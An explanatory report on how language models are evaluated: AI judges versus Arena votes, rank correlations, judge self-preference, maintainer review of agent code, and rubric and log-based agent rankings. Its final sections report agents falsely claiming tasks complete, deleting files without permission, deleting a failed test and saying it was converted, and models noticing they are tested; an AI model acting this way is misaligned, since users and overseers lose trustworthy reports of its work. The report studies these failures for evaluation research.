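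A judge that often disagrees with individual voters can still produce a good ranking if its errors are random. Suppose users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and the agreement between a judge's judgments and their votes has a kappa of 0.17. If the errors fall equally on both models, the judge will prefer A about 51.7% of the time. Showing that A is ahead then takes about 3,300 judgments, compared with about 100 user votes. At the lowest price above, 3,300 judgments cost less than a dollar.

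Collecting more judgments does not help if the judge's errors favour one model, for example because the judge rates that model's answers higher for being longer. Gao and colleagues also found that the judges that best predicted people's choices between individual answers did not always produce the rankings closest to Arena's. Researchers therefore have to test the whole ranking as well as the judge.

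### From 98.6% to 0.48

Li and colleagues reported a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking when they introduced Arena-Hard. Less than two years later, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Arena-Hard 2.0 with 22 reference models and found an average correlation of 0.48.

Part of the gap arises because the two figures are different statistics. The 98.6% is a Spearman correlation, which is usually higher than a Kendall correlation, like the 0.48, for the same two lists. Spearman's depends on how far each model's rank differs between the lists. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that the lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.48 means that 74% of pairs are in the same order and 26% are reversed.

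| Test | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 2024, with style control | 0.986 | 0.937 | 97% |
| Arena-Hard, 2024, without style control | 0.932 | 0.800 | 90% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, 2026, average of 22 reference models | | 0.480 | 74% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, 2026, all models compared directly | | 0.495 | 75% |

The 98.6% also came from the most favourable comparison, which applied style control to both rankings and used only Arena's votes on hard English prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's questions. The fairest figure to compare with 0.48 is the Kendall correlation of 0.80 with Arena's general English ranking.

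The remaining fall, from 0.80 to 0.48, has several possible causes. The 2024 test covered 20 models ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna-33B, a much weaker open model. The 2026 test used different questions, DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and 22 newer models, such as o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither study changed the models, questions and judge one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

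One likely cause of the lower correlations is that the models were closer in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues also found lower Spearman correlations than the early studies, between 0.48 and 0.78, and attribute them to comparing stronger models that were closer together. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 models. The 95% interval for the best judge's correlation of 0.78 runs from 0.47 to 0.92.

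### Telling similar models apart

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of closeness directly. They calculated Kendall correlations using only pairs of models whose Arena scores were within a set distance of each other, then reduced that distance step by step. They left out pairs whose 95% intervals on Arena overlapped, so voters had a clear favourite in every remaining pair.

The correlation fell sharply for almost every judge. With AlpacaEval's questions and GPT-4o as the judge, it dropped by 25 points for pairs about 40 Arena points apart, a gap at which users prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Arena's top ten models in early September 2026 were even closer together. Developers face the same problem when they compare versions of the same model, which is one of the main uses of AI judges.

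Researchers can reduce some of the error by changing the design of the test. Arena-Hard's questions produced rankings closer to Arena's than AlpacaEval's did. A simple choice between two answers usually worked better than Arena-Hard's five-point scale. With AlpacaEval's questions and GPT-4o as the judge, the Spearman correlation was 0.88 for the simple choice and 0.66 for the five-point scale.

The choice of reference model matters too. If models A and B both lose to the reference on a question, the result doesn't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, the strongest of their 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions. The Kendall correlation with Arena was only 0.324 when o3 was the reference, compared with 0.581 when Qwen3 32B was.

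A comparison between two models is informative only when they get different results against the reference model. On average, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the best choice on this measure. A test needs 617 informative comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of them. That takes about 1,370 questions with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750.

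Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference model of middling strength, which should win and lose often. With only two or three models, they advise comparing them directly. But a better reference would not fully solve the problem, because even comparing every model with every other raised the correlation with Arena only to 0.495.

### Fixed judges and retired judges

An AI judge's main advantage over voters, besides cost, is that researchers can ask it the same question again. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers each, twice, with identical prompts. The judges were highly consistent, changing only two of their 200 verdicts, but they matched people's preferences just 67% of the time.

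This advantage disappears if the judge changes. Most of these benchmarks use a commercial model by default, and its owner can update it without notice or withdraw it. For example, several benchmarks used GPT-4o as a judge before OpenAI decided to retire it (Lushtaku et al.). Once a judge is withdrawn, nobody can check an old score or add a new model to the leaderboard using the same judge.

Replacing the judge can change the ranking considerably, so a model may rise without having improved. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judges on the same questions and models. The Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B.

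If a benchmark's developers have saved every model's answers, they can rescore them all with the new judge. For 100 models with 1,000 judgments each, this would cost between $25 and $416 at the prices Lushtaku and colleagues measured. The new scores would be comparable with each other but not with the old ones. Running both judges for a while would show how much of any ranking change came from the switch.

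An open model is a safer judge because researchers can keep a copy that nobody else can change. Lushtaku and colleagues found that open judges matched Arena's votes about as well as the commercial ones they tested. Their software, JudgeArena, records the judge, prompt, settings and software versions for every run so others can repeat it.

A fixed judge that anyone can run is also easier to game, because a developer can test answers on it privately until one scores well. The null-model researchers did this with GPT-4. A hand-written version of their successful answer had a length-corrected win rate of 76.8%. Adding an opening that they refined by trial and error on the judge raised the rate to 86.5%.

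## Do automatic scores and human preferences rank models the same way?

Researchers design AI-judged benchmarks to reproduce Arena's ranking. Automatic benchmarks have other purposes, such as testing mathematics or programming, so they need not agree with voters. In practice, automatic scores and human votes usually agree when one model is much better than another, and often disagree when models are close. There is little evidence about which better predicts results in real use.

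### Four models of one family

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's four Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They ran the models on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject separately. Paid annotators also compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three annotators rated each comparison from 1 to 7 by how strongly they preferred one model over the other.

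Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences. But on safety and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings from people. Ratings for language help and open questions had little relation to scores on most benchmarks.

The study's weakness is that each correlation rests on four models. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically one time in 24. The models also differ mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests could correlate even if they measure different abilities.

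Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few models.

### Ten models with the same starting point

A newer experiment, reported in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots of the same size. Ten leading AI models, working as agents, each trained a chatbot from the same Nvidia base model. The researchers tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks, and people compared them in blind votes at a conference and online.

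Huang and colleagues measured how far each chatbot's score had moved from the base model's towards that of Nvidia's own chatbot, so that they could combine benchmarks with different scales. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model scored 34.2 and Nvidia's chatbot 64.3, so a chatbot that scored 54.8 had moved 68% of the way. A chatbot's "benchmark progress" is the median of this percentage over 12 benchmarks.

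Benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, or 0.72 with style control. With ten models, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.65, so the link is probably real. Its strength is very uncertain because the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, and the ratings are also based on only 795 votes.

Individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Subject | Scored by | Rank correlation with human rating |
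|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat | AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat | AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Program | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Program | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | Program | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Competition mathematics | Program | -0.30 |

The chatbot that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained had the best AIME score, 66.7%, but ranked eighth of ten among voters. It learned to reason at length before answering, which helps with hard mathematics, but in the voting its reasoning sometimes left no space for the answer. The low correlation for AIME is also partly due to the test itself. It has 30 questions, and eight of the ten chatbots solved about three or fewer, so their scores barely distinguish them.

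Voters strongly favoured longer answers, which won 72% of the votes that picked a winner, and 81% when they were more than 6.7 times as long as the other answer. The typical length of a chatbot's answers had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its rating before style control, so ranking the ten chatbots by length alone would have matched the voters about as well as the 12 benchmarks did. Some of this preference was reasonable, because several of the lowest-rated chatbots gave very short answers that may have left out something useful.

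### Agreement that comes from AI judges

The two benchmarks whose scores correlate most with the human ratings, WildBench and Arena-Hard, both use an AI judge to score chat answers. The high correlations show that the judges and the voters liked the same chatbots, but not that those chatbots gave more accurate answers. AI judges often share people's preference for longer answers.

AI judges also scored three of the 12 benchmarks in the progress measure. Without those three, the correlation between the published scores and the style-controlled rating falls from 0.72 to about 0.5. With only ten models, both the drop and the remaining correlation could be due to chance. The headline figure of 0.73 is therefore not a clean comparison of automatic scores with human preferences.

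Some automatic tests match voters well. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. The rank correlation was 0.92 for IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as those about format. Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval, which both use AI judges, reached 0.91 and 0.75. A test can therefore agree with voters without an AI judge, even if it checks something much narrower than answer quality.

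### When votes improve and benchmarks do not

In a second round, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. They then repeated the benchmarks and collected new votes. Eight of the ten chatbots moved closer to Nvidia's in the human ratings, but benchmark scores hardly changed. The correlation between benchmark progress and the style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 to 0.30. Changes in the two measures showed no clear relationship (correlation of -0.19).

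DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's chatbot gained 172 points in the votes relative to Nvidia's, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Its median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its chatbot to write more. But length can't explain every gain, because another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

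MiniMax M3.1 Flash's chatbot gained 68 points in human voting but lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress. Much of the loss came from the format of its answers, which a person could still have understood. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final "Answer:" line that the scoring program reads, compared with 80 in the first round.

The second round had different voters and questions, so we can't attribute the lower correlation to training on votes. Some of the weakest chatbots had also caught up with the others, and correlations tend to fall when models become more alike.

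### Why close competitors are harder to rank

Two tests can disagree about similar models even if they measure exactly the same ability. Suppose each test's score is a model's true ability plus an independent chance error. If the errors have the same typical size on both tests, the correlation between the scores is

r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true ability among the models and E is the variance of each test's error.

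If the standard deviation is 100 points for true ability and 20 for error, the correlation between the tests' scores is 100² / (100² + 20²), or about 0.96. If ability has a standard deviation of only 10 points, the correlation is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the tests would put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order in the first case and 56% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

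More questions or votes can reduce the error. Reducing it from 20 points to 5 would raise the second correlation from 0.2 to 0.8. However, more data will not make the tests agree if they measure different things.

Liu and colleagues' study of 23 models, ranked from 10th to 119th on Arena, also shows weaker agreement among the top models. In the published scores, IFEval and Arena-Hard each have a correlation of about 0.9 with Arena across all 23 models. Among the 11 highest-ranked, the correlation is about 0.34 for IFEval and 0.51 for Arena-Hard. The two lower correlations could be due to chance. The correlation for the full list could easily mislead a developer choosing between two leading models.

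With even fewer models, the correlation can take almost any value. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tests of AI research agents with Arena's ranking of models that search the web. The rank correlations ranged from -0.90 to 0.94, but each was based on only four to six models. Five of the six models were within 17 Arena points of each other, and at a 17-point gap the higher-rated model wins only about 52% of votes. The 0.94 came from the paper's own test, which was scored by an AI judge.

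Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with Arena-Hard 2.0 that a poorly chosen reference model can also make an AI-judged ranking less accurate. On average over their 22 reference models, the rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking the judge produced by comparing all the models directly with each other, but only 0.48 with Arena's ranking. Most of the disagreement with Arena therefore probably had other causes, such as chance error in the scores or real differences in questions and preferences.

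### Different questions and different users

Agreement also depends on whether a benchmark tests what its users need. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmarks in three languages with people's votes on models for Basque. Average scores on the Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes. The English benchmarks had a positive correlation that could have been due to chance, and the Spanish ones had no correlation on average. The benchmarks that best matched the votes included some that people had written in Basque rather than translated from English.

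Even when a benchmark covers the right subject, accuracy is only one reason for a vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* used 115,396 Arena votes to estimate how different qualities of an answer affect people's choices, with an AI model marking each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. If two answers were otherwise alike, one marked 7 would beat one marked 3 in 73% of votes, but one marked 10 would beat one marked 7 in only 57%. Serious errors lose many votes, but smaller ones affect votes less than a large difference in length does.

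The same study measured the models' ability with an index of seven benchmarks. If two answers had the same accuracy and style, a model ten points higher on the index would win about 53% of votes. The full advantage would be larger, because higher-scoring models also tended to give more accurate answers. But only 9% of the variation in accuracy was between models. The rest was between answers from the same model, so a weaker model often gives the better answer to a particular question.

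Users also disagree with each other. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues that calculated a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. These rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, or 0.43 when the researchers used Elo ratings instead. Much of the disagreement may be chance, because one person casts far fewer votes than all users combined, but a model that most people prefer could still be the wrong choice for a particular user.

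### Why agreement does not prove validity

When an automatic test and a group of voters rank models the same way, both may be measuring a general ability that helps with most tasks. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that either measures the specific skill it is supposed to test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) estimated eight underlying skills from benchmark results. For 13 models, the average of these skills correlated with Arena's scores, but models with similar Arena scores could have quite different strengths. The overall ranking would not help a user who needs a particular strength choose between such models.

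Schaeffer and colleagues also found signs of a general ability. They reduced their correlations to three underlying factors, the largest of which linked most benchmarks to most human ratings. But correlations across four models can have at most three factors, however many abilities the tests cover, so the number of factors reflects the small sample. The largest factor could simply be model size.

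Automatic scores and human preferences can also agree because they share a bias. If an AI judge and human voters both reward long answers, padding will raise a model's score with both. The correlation between an automatic test and a preference test can also rise if a developer trains a model heavily on benchmark questions and tunes its style to please voters. The model would then rise in both rankings without improving at its intended use.

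Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. MiniMax's chatbot lost marks for leaving out a line people didn't need. DeepSeek's gained votes after it started writing longer answers. To find out which measure is right, researchers need a third source of evidence, such as an expert's assessment of the same work.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Programming allows such a check because experts can review the same code that the software tests scored. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, "main" is the project's official code, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from four versions of Claude and from GPT-5.

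The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. METR asked them to review it as they normally would, but not to reject it for lacking tests. To measure how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest realistic rate, so a model with acceptable patches on 34% of tasks would score 50%.

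Even with this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the software tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards. Comparing models only by test results can miss these differences. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models.

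METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. But OpenAI's audits found many tests that reject correct patches. If tests reject correct patches more often than METR's small check suggests, the real gap is smaller.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable code. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' changes succeeded when the agents responded to reviewers' comments and gradually met their expectations, a process that a single review leaves out.

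METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff, rather than the maintainers, then reviewed 15 patches and found none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do the main task correctly. METR estimated that patches that passed would take another 26 minutes on average to fix. The original programmers had spent 1.3 hours on a typical task, so the agent's work could still have saved time. METR points out that smaller projects may have lower standards for tests and documentation.

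These studies compare software tests with expert review rather than casual votes. A maintainer knows the project, decides whether a patch is good enough to use and gives reasons for rejecting it, whereas an Arena user chooses between two answers without having to check either. METR's results show that tests miss qualities experts care about, but they don't show that ordinary voters would notice those qualities. Expert review is also partly subjective, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their projects had already accepted.

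### Which score better predicts results in use?

METR also found in early 2025 that experienced developers took longer when they used AI. The best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a high automatic score did not mean that the models saved time.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up. The size of the effect is uncertain because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed. But these trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they can't show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly.

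The closest test for user satisfaction involves voice assistants. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) reports 776 ratings from people who each had a ten-minute conversation with one of seven models. The conversations included open chat and tasks that required tool use. Average scores on 40 benchmark tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with people's satisfaction, which is calculated from the scores themselves instead of the ranks.

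Gan and colleagues then selected a smaller set of benchmark questions and weighted them to predict the ratings, which raised the correlation to 0.98. They used only seven models, so the method needs testing on new ones. Participants complained about long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the benchmarks did not emphasise.

Satisfaction may not predict the quality of the finished work either, as Naveed and Fain's study of email feedback suggested.

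None of these studies tests automatic and preference-based rankings against the same measure of how well models perform in actual use. A direct test could give similar groups of workers different models for several weeks, then measure how much correct work each group finished and how much it had to redo. Researchers could compare those results with each model's earlier automatic score and Arena score. They would need many models, including some close competitors, because a study of four or seven models could not reliably show which ranking better predicted the results.

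## Can real users' tasks be scored by something firmer than a vote?

Some benchmarks use the kinds of tasks people bring to a chatbot or coding agent but replace the overall vote with an answer key, a list of criteria or a record of what the model did. Human judgment still shapes these scores, but earlier, when someone chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. If the developers publish those choices, outsiders can check them more easily than they can check a vote.

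### Borrowed answer keys

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tried to use answer keys to score models on the kinds of questions people actually ask, which differ from exam questions like those in MMLU. The researchers collected real questions from the web and, for each one, looked for the most similar question in existing benchmarks that have answer keys. They might match a question about splitting a restaurant bill with a school mathematics problem about percentages. The model answers only the benchmark question. If its answer is free text, a language model checks whether it agrees with the key.

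Ni and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.96 with Arena, at about 6% of the cost of running MMLU. They measured it on models from early 2024, and it may not hold for current ones. Arena-Hard also agreed closely with Arena that year, but the agreement had weakened by 2026. Someone would need to repeat the comparison with current models to show whether the 0.96 still holds.

The developers planned to keep MixEval up to date by repeating the matching with new questions from the web. This changes which benchmark questions appear in the test, but they still come from the same old public benchmarks, including GSM8K, most of which at least one recent model can recite. The matching also works badly for requests that don't resemble any question with an answer key, such as a request for a wedding toast.

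### Marking an answer against a rubric

A rubric can score free-text answers even when a question has no single right answer. Experts list what a good answer to each question should and should not contain, and an AI judge decides whether each item applies. This is meant to keep a confident tone or attractive layout from deciding the result, as they can in a vote.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses this method for medical advice. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, which 262 physicians helped to write. The conversations are designed to resemble real use, though many are synthetic. Each criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points, which the judge does not see. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

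Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether he should take an antacid. A small invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +6 | No |
| Puts the most urgent advice first | +4 | Yes |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | -5 | Yes |

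The answer earns 10 + 4 - 5, or 9 points. Only the positive criteria count towards the maximum, which is 20, so the score is 45%. If the judge overlooks the unexplained medical terms, the score rises to 70%. Unlike a vote for one of two answers, this score comes with a list of reasons, so a doctor who disagrees with it can point to the line that is wrong.

### Judges that pass their own failures

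A precise list of criteria does not stop a judge from favouring its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check. They took instructions such as "no commas" from IFEval and software tests from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and asked 12 AI judges whether each answer met them. Because the researchers knew the right verdicts, they could count how often a judge passed an answer that had failed. They then calculated

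self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 when the two rates are equal.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges significantly favoured themselves. GPT-5's ratio there was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct, so a judge can be very accurate overall and still be far too lenient on its own mistakes.

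GPT-5 is good at programming, so its mistakes might be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest. Difficulty may explain more of the ratio for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which was about 6 overall but only 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, where chance could account for the difference from 1.

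On IFEval, self-preference was much weaker when judges used a rubric than when they compared two answers directly, perhaps because a judge recognises its own answer more easily beside another model's. But asking the judge for a single overall mark worked about as well as a rubric. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias further but did not remove it.

No program can supply the correct verdicts for HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as a reference. Six of the 12 judges tested were significantly more lenient toward their own answers than toward those of unrelated models, four were significantly stricter, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 raised its own score by almost 5 points out of 100 relative to how it scored models in general, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by nearly 11. The true bias may be larger,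 because the five-judge panel included a member of every judge's family and could have shared some of that judge's preferences.

Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was weaker for instruction following, which is easier to verify. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced the bias on IFEval. On a medical benchmark, removing such criteria could discard questions of tone and caution that the physicians particularly wanted to test.

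### Would a maintainer merge the code?

FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses rubrics for a different purpose. They are meant to catch code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers would reject, a problem METR had found in SWE-bench Verified. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

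The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style. It then changes the code, and the benchmark checks the change in several ways:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | The benchmark runs tests on it. An AI model can first adapt the tests to the agent's choice of names and wording. |
| Does it break the project's build or style rules? | The benchmark runs the project's own commands. |
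| Do the agent's own tests catch the problem? | The benchmark runs them on the old code, where they should fail. |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | A program checks which files and how many lines changed, sometimes with help from an AI model. |
| Is the code well written? | An AI judge reads it against a written criterion. |

Maintainers mark each criterion either as a blocker, meaning they would not accept a change that fails it, or as a lesser point of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose a task has two blockers worth 5 and 2 points and two quality criteria worth 2 and 1. A change that fails only the 2-point quality criterion scores 80%, while one that fails only the 2-point blocker scores zero.

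The adapted tests address a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a working patch could fail because it gave a function a different name from the one the tests used. But an AI model that rewrites a test may also make it too easy. To check for both faults, each task's author has to try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then write a correct but unusual one to see whether it fails. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than in other benchmarks, but they describe this figure in two ways. In one place it is the rate of wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it covers all errors compared with several leading benchmarks.

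One task shows how strict a blocker can be. A C++ project needed a new function, LOG_WARNING, to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, but the change failed a blocker that required the new function for the whole message. If someone later made LOG_WARNING send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

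That is a sensible reason to ask for a correction, but it may not justify a score of zero, since another maintainer might accept the change with a comment. FrontierCode's maintainers also do not review each agent's change. They write the criteria in advance, and programs and AI judges apply them, so the verdict is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. Asking other maintainers to review some of the same changes without seeing the scores, as METR did, would test that prediction directly.

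### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this method but makes the tasks larger and the standards higher. It draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should work out. For example, the task may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, and a thorough agent fixes both. OpenAI considered it a flaw in SWE-bench Verified that some tests check for things the task does not mention. Cognition includes such requirements on purpose, because people often give agents incomplete instructions. The two cases differ in whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the task and the code, and someone has to judge that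 for every criterion.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found small errors in the original changes, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole. Correcting these flaws makes the benchmark a more accurate test of good code, but the standard is no longer just what maintainers accept.

Cognition published these scores in October 2026:

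| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | -9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | -10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | -19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | -21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | -22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | -26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | -24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | -26.5 |

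In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are average scores, not the share of changes that pass. A passing change can score less than 100%, so if every task counts equally, Claude Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 45.5% of the time.

The gap between the best and worst of these eight models grew from about 11 points to 28. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but does not by itself show that the new criteria are closer to what maintainers want. Each score also comes from the model's best reasoning setting, so a model with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. In the first version, Cognition limited this by averaging five runs at each setting.

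Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot see or dispute most of the criteria. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

### What users and logs reveal about agents

Arena has looked for evidence other than votes in the work people do on its site. In June 2026 it began ranking agents without asking users to compare two answers. An agent may take many steps to produce a program or a report, and a user who sees two finished products side by side cannot easily tell how each was made. In July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

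In Agent Arena, a user gives a task to a single agent, and the site chooses the underlying model at random. Arena described five measures when it launched the ranking in June 2026:

| Measure | What counts as good | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last button press on the task is approval | The user |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | The user's messages |
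| Response to correction | The user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake | The user's messages |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few further commands after one of its commands fails | The log |
| Invented tools | The agent does not call a tool that does not exist | The log |

The buttons and the record of invented tools need little interpretation. It takes more judgment to decide whether a message is a complaint, or whether a command failed because of the agent or the system it was running on. Arena does not specify who or what makes these judgments in its description of the method. The site handled 160,480 agent tasks in one week, far too many for people to read, so a language model probably makes most of them.

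For each measure, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model's results are than the average model's. If users confirm success on 62% of tasks with model A and 55% on average across all models, A's result is +7 points. Arena then averages the model's results on the five measures. The site assigns models at random, so a model should not score badly just because it got the hardest tasks.

Random assignment protects some measures better than others. Only users who see a mistake write a correction, so the third measure covers only sessions in which the agent did something wrong. Suppose model A makes mistakes only on very hard tasks, while B also makes many mistakes that are easy to fix. B could then have the better record of accepted fixes, although A is the better agent. The measure of recovery from errors has the same weakness.

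The measures of confirmed success and praise also depend on what the user notices. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the claim may press the approval button and say thank you, which raises the agent's score on both measures.

On 18 November 2026, Arena relaunched this ranking as the Agent Arena Index, with revised measures and definitions, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

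### The Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena published a separate index that measures bluffing and similar behaviour directly. According to IT之家, it covers actions that the user did not ask for, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims that a task is complete. Arena uses real sessions because, it argues, fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested.

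The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

Grok 4.7's good result is surprising because the model had one of the highest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. Both results can be right, because Gray Swan designs scenarios in which a harmful shortcut is available, while most ordinary sessions may not have one. The two results also count different behaviours. A company choosing a model should therefore not treat either as a general measure of honesty.

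A similar study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. An AI judge read each session's record and applied a rubric, with a separate mark for difficult cases. Arena has 90,000 sessions to label, so it almost certainly has to rely on an AI judge too, at least for a first reading.

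Rare behaviour is hard to measure this way, even with a good judge. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a false claim of completion. If the judge finds all 20 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 980, it will flag about 40 sessions, about half of them wrongly. A model that never made a false claim would still appear to do so in 2% of sessions. The ranking could also be unfair if the judge makes more mistakes with some models than with others, for example because those models write vaguer reports of their work.

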